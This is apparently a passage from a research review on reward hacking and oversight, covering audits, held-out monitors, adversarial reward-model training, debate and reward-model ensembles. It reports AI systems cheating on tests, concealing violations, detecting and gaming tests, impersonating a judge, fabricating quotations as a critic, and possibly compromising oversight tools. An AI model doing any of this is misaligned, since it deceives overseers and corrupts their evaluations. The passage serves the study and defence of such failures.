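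The agent in this model understands the lottery and weighs a sanction it has never experienced, but a policy that learns by trial and error may not. If one job in 100 is audited and an audit has a 10 percent chance of detecting a hidden violation, only one hidden violation in 1,000 receives the sanction of 6,000, and training may reinforce hundreds of violations before one is punished. Gans and Holden concede that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that concealment may use none of the agent's own resources if it can use the provider's. False alarms also limit how large the sanction can be, as they limit the penalty for flagged work in training. If audits wrongly flag 2 percent of honest work, the agent loses an average of 6,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.2 per honest job.

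### What can end the chain

A chain of checks can end at any check for which the regress argument fails. There are three main candidates:

- ground truth, a source of correct labels that the optimiser cannot influence
- a test that the developers keep out of training
- an overseer with no stake in the result

Ground truth is the strongest of these. Proof checkers supply it for formal statements, and the audit correction of Moya and colleagues assumes it is available for a sample of answers. The objection is that it usually covers a narrower question than the one people care about. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that a hand-written verifier checks only what its author wrote it to check. Its author may also have misunderstood the task in the same way as whoever configured the agent.

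One example comes from a company that records the contents of public web pages. Between two observations, 298 pages changed, and 294 of them kept exactly the same length. A check that compared lengths would have used accurate data that nobody had tampered with, and would have missed nearly every change. For many tasks, the decisive evidence also arrives too late to train on. Running for five years without trouble is a good test of a program's quality, but nobody can wait that long to set a reward.

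### Tests kept out of training

A test that affects neither the reward nor the choice of model is still a proxy, but nothing optimises against it. Hochberg uses this for what he calls a divergence test, which compares the monitor used in training with an independent one. Suppose that 20 percent of an agent's runs contain hidden cheating, of which the training monitor catches 10 percent and the independent monitor 60 percent. The two monitors flag 2 and 12 percent of runs. In general, the difference is

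(independent catch rate − training catch rate) × share of runs with hidden cheating,

so it is zero if training has really removed the cheating. This assumes that the monitors agree about open cheating and that neither flags honest work.

A difference of zero proves less, because both monitors may miss the same things. Hochberg cites experiments in which models trained to evade one probe also evaded some probes that were not used in training.

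As with any monitor kept out of the reward, the protection weakens once developers use the results to choose a version. Suppose that every version of a model secretly cheats and that the independent test misses this one time in ten. Developers who retrain until a version passes will need ten versions on average, and will then release a model that cheats. Testing that many versions is realistic, since Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Hochberg therefore recommends a fresh evaluation whenever earlier results have guided a choice.

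An agent may also recognise the test. Hochberg recounts an experiment by a researcher named Ofria on digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve. Ofria removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents, and the survivors evolved to detect the test and stop copying while it ran. Tracking the copying rate along each line of descent finally contained them. The equivalent for AI is to monitor agents in real use. That may be getting harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

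Making tests indistinguishable from real work could turn this problem into an advantage. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an agent that cannot tell whether its current task is a test. This uncertainty can lead a misaligned agent to reveal itself in some tests and to behave well on real tasks in case they are tests. These effects last only as long as the agent cannot tell the difference, and Claude Fable 5.2 already behaved better when a line in its prompt identified a task as part of a benchmark.

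### Overseers with no stake

An overseer who gains nothing from a favourable verdict has no reason to pass bad work, but neutrality does not help them see what is wrong with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's audit therefore gets zero if it runs the audited company's own model on the company's own account of events.

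They illustrate this with an agent that checks invoices and misses a problem because a supplier's note contains hidden instructions. Under their assumptions, these are the chances that an audit finds and reports the problem:

| Auditor | Technology and evidence | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family, ordinary logs | 5.9% |
| External firm | Same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% |
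| Internal team | Different technology, attested evidence | 51.6% |

These numbers depend largely on the assumptions and are not measurements, but they show why replacing an internal team with an outside firm may achieve little if both rely on the same model.

The investigators of the July 2026 incident were outsiders, but they still had to trust AI systems of the kind they were investigating. Two staff members of METR (2026) and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and tens of thousands of messages and files to examine, far more than three people could read. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the incident. They did not believe that it had deceived them, but they could not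 confirm this. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the AI analysis at roughly $400,000.

The same dependence can arise long before an audit begins. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns about AI systems helping write the monitors, evaluations and logging systems that later oversee AI. An agent could then compromise its oversight in advance. *Who Audits the Auditors?* concludes from experiments with AI auditors that independence is a property of the system around a model, not of the model itself.

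Human reviewers avoid some of these problems but have little time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator whose AI flags possible violations for people to review. When the reviewers are already busy, more flags can produce a backlog instead of deterrence, so the AI's false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate.

Designers who cannot find an overseer with no stake may do better with overseers whose stakes conflict, such as agents rewarded for exposing one another's mistakes. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) derive conditions under which agents of unknown alignment can discipline one another, and consider both peer scoring and rewards that make agents compete. The obvious risk is collusion. For example, two agents built on the same model may find it easier to agree on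 a false report than to expose each other's mistakes.

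## Adversarial testing and adversarial training

Designers can also set a model against the judge itself. They train an attacker, which earns reward for finding outputs that the judge overrates, and use its finds to repair the judge. The full procedure is a loop:

1. The attacker searches for outputs that the judge scores highly.
2. Someone or something labels which of these outputs are actually bad.
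3. The designers retrain the judge on the labelled outputs.
4. The attacker starts again on the retrained judge.

The first two steps alone are adversarial testing, which finds faults. The whole loop is adversarial training, which tries to remove them.

Suppose the designers of the coding agent attack their gaming test when the penalty for a flag is 1. The unforeseen shortcut then scores 0.85 and honest work 0.58, so a good attacker will find the shortcut. If the labeller recognises it as gaming, and retraining raises the shortcut's flag rate from 5 to 60 percent, its score falls to 0.30 and honest work scores higher. But if the labeller mistakes the shortcut for honest work, retraining will make the test even less likely to flag it. The attacker saves the labeller effort by picking out the outputs most worth checking, but someone still has to judge whether those outputs meet the goal.

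### Attacking one reward model with the help of another

People could label the attacker's finds, but this is expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, let a second reward model do it. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model likes and the second one dislikes. The attacker earns

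target's score − λ × second model's score,

provided that the target scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Any response that fails this condition earns less than any that meets it.

Suppose λ is 10 and the target gives a response a score of 2. The attacker earns 12 if the second model scores the response −1, but −18 if the second model also scores it 2.

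Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacker's responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an ordinary response, marked the ordinary response as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the target's retraining data. They also attacked three leading reward models, and asked people and a language model, Llama 405B, whether the attacker's responses really were worse than the ones they had outscored.

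| Target | Fault the attacker found | Attacks confirmed by people | Attacks confirmed by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Rewards repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Rewards gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Rewards leaving out punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The middle row shows how much the choice of labeller can matter. People confirmed most of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, but the language model missed most of them, perhaps because the same gibberish worked on it too.

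Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss responses that all the reward models overrate. The formula actually penalizes such responses. In the example above, the attacker loses 18 points for a response that fools both models, so training steers the attacker away from the faults the models share.

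### What a failed search shows

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of retraining, when the attacker no longer succeeded. This shows only that their attacker could not find another fault. A different attacker might still succeed, which would prove that a fault remained.

The Adv-RM paper's own comparison illustrates this. In a test where a larger reward model supplied the "true" scores, the paper also tried two older attack methods, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that rewrites a text in another style. By a strict standard, neither older method produced a successful attack, while Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. Anyone who had tried only the older methods would have thought the reward model sound, much as the designers of Tramèr's image detectors trusted tests against a fixed set of attacks.

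A search can also miss an exploit because it is too small. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the attacker's true success rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But if the attacker finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, a search of that size would miss it about 90 percent of the time. A training run with a million similar attempts would find the exploit about 100 times and reinforce it from the first occurrence.

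A search can also appear to fail when the attacker finds a serious loophole but the labeller mistakenly records it as good work.

### Training an auditor alongside the attacker

A retrained reward model stays fixed while a new policy trains on it, and the policy may find faults the attacker missed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a detector that adjusts the reward throughout training, instead of retraining the reward model.

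They first train two components against each other. The Hacker is a language model that looks for exploits in the reward model. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability, A, that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximises

R + λ log A − β × D.

- R is the reward model's score, so the Hacker gains from any response that the reward model likes, deserved or not.
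- λ log A is the cost of looking suspicious. It is zero if the Auditor is certain that the response is genuine. With λ at 1, the Hacker loses about 0.1 when A is 0.9 and 2.3 when A is 0.1.
- D measures how far the Hacker has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. This term discourages degenerate text.

The Auditor needs labelled examples of genuine responses and of exploits. For the genuine ones, Beigi and colleagues use responses that people preferred in existing data, after checking them with task-specific measures. They choose the exploits from the Hacker's outputs using an automatic score, (1 − C) × G.

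G is the amount by which the output's reward exceeds that of the response people preferred, divided by the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. C compares directions in the reward model's activations. It is close to 1 if the Hacker's output differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred response does. With G at 2, a C of 0.9 gives a score of 0.2, and a C of 0.1 gives 1.8. The output with the lower C is more likely to be an exploit, because it earned its high reward for something other than the qualities people preferred.

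The Auditor also trains on old exploits that it still misses, so that it does not forget them. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

R × A^γ,

where γ sets how severe the Auditor's effect is. On a set of high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, a response with the first value keeps 79 percent of its reward and one with the second keeps 4 percent. (This works only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.)

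They tested the method on flattery, needless length and cheating on programming tests. These are the results for one of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Gives in to a user who is wrong | Average length in tokens | Cheats on programming tests | Passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
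| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's finds | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on what the Hacker found reduced cheating slightly more than Adv-RM did, and the Auditor reduced it much more than either. Even so, the model cheated almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

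The method labels individual exploits automatically, using the reward model's activations and people's earlier preferences, so an exploit that resembles what people preferred can be labelled genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that the preference data may be faulty. The automatic labels worked well on their three tasks. When they labelled exploits with task-specific measures instead, cheating on programming tests ended at 19.8 percent, slightly worse than with the automatic labels.

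The Auditor mostly learns to detect the kinds of exploit that its Hacker produces. After training on flattery or length alone, it distinguished a programming exploit from genuine work in only 55 to 58 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Freezing the Auditor adds another risk, because the final policy is rewarded for scoring well with both the reward model and the Auditor, which is nearly what the Hacker was rewarded for, but the Auditor can no longer adapt. Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to remain effective because the Hacker has already attacked it harder than ordinary training would. Their results support this for models of seven to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

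### Giving the judge an opposing argument

An attacker can also show what it finds directly to the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to debate a question in short statements, after which a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that pointing out a real mistake would be a good way to win, which would let the judge assess answers too hard to assess unaided.

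In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a version of this as a remedy for reward hacking. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play two roles. As Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it writes a critique of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob's is the share against.

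The judge stays the same throughout training. It can solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy can at first, but the policy soon overtakes it. The judge alone decides whether Bob's objections count. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to measure the results and to train one more model for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
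|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. Its effect on the judge's reliability was more important. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy alone can hide such a failure. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 90 percent of both the right and the wrong ones, 66 of its verdicts are correct but its coefficient is 0.

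Without Bob, the coefficient fell steadily, and Alice's reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and was doing so about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Developers without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would probably value this stability more than the extra two points.

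The two-point gain is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reaches the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but they had only three runs without debate and four with it. They acknowledge that the calculation overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice exploited this judge faster. One critique helped, and a reply from Alice helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone.

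Giving the judge more information does not always have this effect. When the judge had to compare two solutions and pick the better one, Alice learned to exploit it faster than before, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob's role as critic is to stop Alice gaming the judge, but Bob's reward depends on the same judge, so Bob can exploit it too. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a commentary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

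Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, and all the debate results above depend on them. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

The limit also didn't make Bob honest. In most runs, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions but earned reward only when a solution was rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In some critiques Bob identified steps that Alice had skipped, and in others it quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations.

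Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about the critic, Bob, lying. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob can argue misleadingly as long as Alice learns to write correct solutions. This defence is reasonable when someone can check that Alice's answers are still improving, as they could here because they had the true answers. But debate is most useful on tasks without known answers, where it would be hard to tell whether Bob had informed the judge or misled it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still count Bob's exploitation of the judge among the method's main drawbacks, partly because limiting Bob may also suppress good objections.

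A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) turned out less well. They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on an easier set of mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

Alice's accuracy can improve while the judge gets worse because training depends on the difference in reward between good and bad work. Suppose that a judge first accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones. Under harsher critiques, it accepts 30 percent and 10 percent. It now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one on average. If the critic became persuasive enough to make the two rates equal, Alice would earn no more for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

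Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, which left it little to learn, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. That may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and training methods. It is also unclear how much training the critic helps. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than using none. They also cite work by Gould and colleagues, who simulated training by picking the best of several attempts and found that optimising the critic added little.

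A critic can help only if it knows something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate reliably improves a weak judge's verdicts when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The truth must also be able to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

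### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate works best when the critic can point to the mistake. For example, a critic might claim that one function in a long program returns the wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing its steps, the critic disputes one call to a library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

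In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found a way to defeat this process. A dishonest debater can build an argument with many steps, one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false, so the honest debater cannot point out the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor, though standard tests show that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who always knew which one to challenge could factor the number by repeating the process with new values of X.

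Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. But they constructed less obvious examples for all the physics questions they studied. To build one, the debater keeps choosing plausible claims that are about 50 percent likely to be true if the overall answer is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has probably assumed several false claims, which together support almost any answer.

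If the judge distrusts every long argument that the opponent objects to in general terms, a dishonest opponent can defeat a long and correct argument by raising the same objection. Checking one random step in each debate does not help much, because if one step in 1,000 is false, the check finds it about once in 1,000 debates. A judge who could check every step would hardly need a debate. The problem is therefore most serious for work that is too long to check in full and that a single error can ruin, such as a lot of software.

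### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the critic has to do. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a claim on which Bob's probability looks wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. A person judges the last claim. In each round, Alice earns reward in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses reward if she gets the direction wrong.

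Suppose that Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is certainly false and that each part is 90 percent likely to be true, which is consistent if exactly one part is false. Alice chooses a part and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the part is true and Alice gains 0.1. Otherwise Alice loses 0.9. The average is

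0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90 percent is too high also averages zero. Hiding the flaw from Bob gains Alice nothing, because Alice cannot find it either.

This protects the judge from bad arguments, but Bob could also use low probabilities to defeat good ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs 100 separate steps all to be true, ρ is 100, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step could make it certain that at least one is wrong.

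Their main theorem has two halves. Let d be the depth of the debate, meaning how many times Alice may break a claim down.

- An honest prover that knows the answers to its own claims and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, on nearly all problems.
- For any prover, some estimator holds its average earnings to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of problems the prover answers correctly and η is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power.

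A prover that is right half the time can therefore earn at most about half as much as an honest one. The second half of the result does not require stability, so an unstable argument makes the method less useful but not less safe. The method rejects some correct work, such as a delicate proof, to avoid accepting flawed work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could handle the mathematical claims separately.

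The rewards can be very small. With ρ at 4 and d at 2, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/64, so η has to be well below that. The bound on the computing power Bob needs also grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim per round. And although the theorem says that a good enough Bob exists, the procedure that constructs it in the proof requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find such a Bob by itself. The proof also takes the person's final judgement as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. (In July 2026 they published a correction to the theorem, whose first version had defined stability in a way that did not support the proof.)

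The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long texts. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but their models often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it, and we can learn little about the incentives from a prover that cannot write a coherent argument. They do not think the result refutes the theory, and their debates were too shallow to test whether the method defeats obfuscated arguments.

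## Combining several reward models

Designers can score each output with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine the scores instead of repairing a single model. An output that exploits a quirk of one model will often not score highly on the others, so an optimiser may have to find an output that all of them overrate. Comparing the scores can also help designers spot unfamiliar outputs, on which reward models are easiest to exploit. Models trained on the same data tend to agree on outputs like those in the data, so when their scores differ widely, the output is probably unfamiliar.

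### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k models give an output the scores R₁ to Rₖ, the ensemble's score is one of these:

- **Mean:** (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- **Worst case:** the minimum of R₁, …, Rₖ
- **Mean minus variance:** mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the price of disagreement. Here is an invented example with three models and λ at 0.5:

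| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Fools one model | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
| Fools all three | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

Averaging the scores ranks an output that exploits one reward model above honest work, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance ranks the honest work higher. None of these rules works against an output that exploits all three models, and the variance penalty is small in that case because the models' scores agree.

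### Over-optimising a single reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a single reward model rather than an ensemble. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

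They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score closely follows these formulas:

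- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks when the policy picks the best of about 12 answers. By about 1,400 answers the whole gain is gone, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

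Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score. A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

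Simple random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the noise is independent of the true score and both follow a bell curve, optimising the proxy favours outputs with more noise but also keeps raising the true score. With equal variances, for example, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true score. A decline requires other errors, such as ones that grow as outputs become stranger, so an ensemble has to do more than average out noise.

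### Ensembles that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues repeated this experiment with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. The proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

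With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for single models with clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score.

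This design favoured ensembles. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, and the flipped labels were random, so the five members did not all learn the same mistake from the labels. Human raters have systematic habits, such as preferring longer or more polite answers, and every member that learns from their choices can pick these up.

### Why differences in pretraining help

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

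On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On a summarisation task, the largest ones averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. Using the mean rule for best-of-n sampling, Eisenstein and colleagues compared how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model:

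| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models that differ in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models that differ in pretraining | 90% |

A reward model acquires most of its knowledge of language in pretraining, and fine-tuning on preferences teaches it which features to reward. The preference data provides little guidance on how to score outputs unlike those it contains, and models with the same pretraining tend to score such outputs similarly. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this by taking the outputs that one reward model ranked highest and scoring them with the others. Models with the same pretraining also overrated these outputs, while models with different pretraining scored them much lower. The same difference appeared in larger models.

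Even the more diverse ensembles had shared weaknesses. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against them with reinforcement learning, they found several hacks that every member rewarded:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data.
- A policy trained to summarise doubled the length of its summaries and copied much longer passages from the source.
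- A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. All the reward models had learned this weak tendency and extended it far beyond the data. Disagreement among the models is a good warning near the borderline between good and bad answers, but far from the training data they can all be confidently wrong in the same direction.

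Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other rules, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. Reward models trained on comparisons have no common zero, which complicates the use of the minimum. Adding 5 to all of a model's scores for a prompt does not change how it ranks the responses, but it can change which model supplies the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by training each model so that its scores for the two responses in a pair add up to roughly zero.

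### Averaging the models themselves

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this by putting three scoring layers on one shared model. This setup still limited over-optimisation compared with a single reward model.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to make a single model, rather than averaging their scores. In the paper's simplified mathematical analysis, if a fraction p of fine-tuning runs learns to use some feature, averaging scores scales that feature's contribution by p, while averaging weights scales it by p². A quirk that one run in ten learns is therefore scaled by 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. This makes the weight-averaged model less sensitive to mislabelled examples, which different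 runs memorise in different ways.

But averaging does not weaken a feature that every run learns, whether it is real quality or a bias towards long summaries. A policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, according to an AI judge. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise peak quality. The models must share their pretraining for their averaged weights to work, so WARM cannot use the diversity in pretraining that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

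### An ensemble is still one reward function

However designers combine the reward models, the ensemble gives each output a single score, which a training algorithm can optimise like any other. An ensemble can make exploits rarer or harder to find, but by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, its score is still hackable unless it is constant or equivalent to the true reward.

How much harder an ensemble is to game depends on which errors its members share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Averaging many judges removes the noise and the biases peculiar to each judge, but not the bias they have in common. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that a growing ensemble leads to the same policy as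 the true reward if its members' errors average out to zero, but that reward hacking persists if they share errors.

Their analysis also shows why small errors matter so much. For a policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of weight w, overrating an output by e multiplies its odds, relative to a correctly rated output, by exp(e/w). Suppose that w is 0.1:

| Error in the combined score | Effect on the odds |
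|---|---|
| 1, from a single model | × 22,000 |
| 0.45, typical for the mean of five independent models with errors of about 1 | × 90 |
| 0.5, shared by every member | × 150, however many members there are |

Combining five independent reward models is a great improvement over using one, but if the models share an error half as large as the original error, it limits the improvement no matter how many models are combined.

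Outputs that fool every reward model are rare if the models' errors are independent, but more searching makes finding one more likely. A developer who picks the best of 16 answers will almost never find one, but a training run with millions of attempts may well do so.

Training may not need to find a way to exploit every model at once. If the reward is the mean of the models' scores, exploiting one model already raises it, so a policy can learn to exploit the models one after another. With the minimum, exploiting a model doesn't raise the reward unless that model gave the lowest score. This is an advantage of the minimum, but it disappears when one trick works on every model.

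An ensemble of reward models is harder to game than a single model. That can be enough to prevent gaming when the models fail on different outputs and the optimisation is limited, as when Coste and colleagues combined cautious rules for aggregating scores with a small KL penalty. Over a long training run without such limits, an ensemble mainly delays gaming.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers now often use general language models as judges, and a panel can include models from several companies. These differ in their pretraining, so one might expect their errors to differ too. The panel of nine judges whose votes were worth about two, mentioned earlier in connection with auditors, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli calculated the number of effective votes as

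k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

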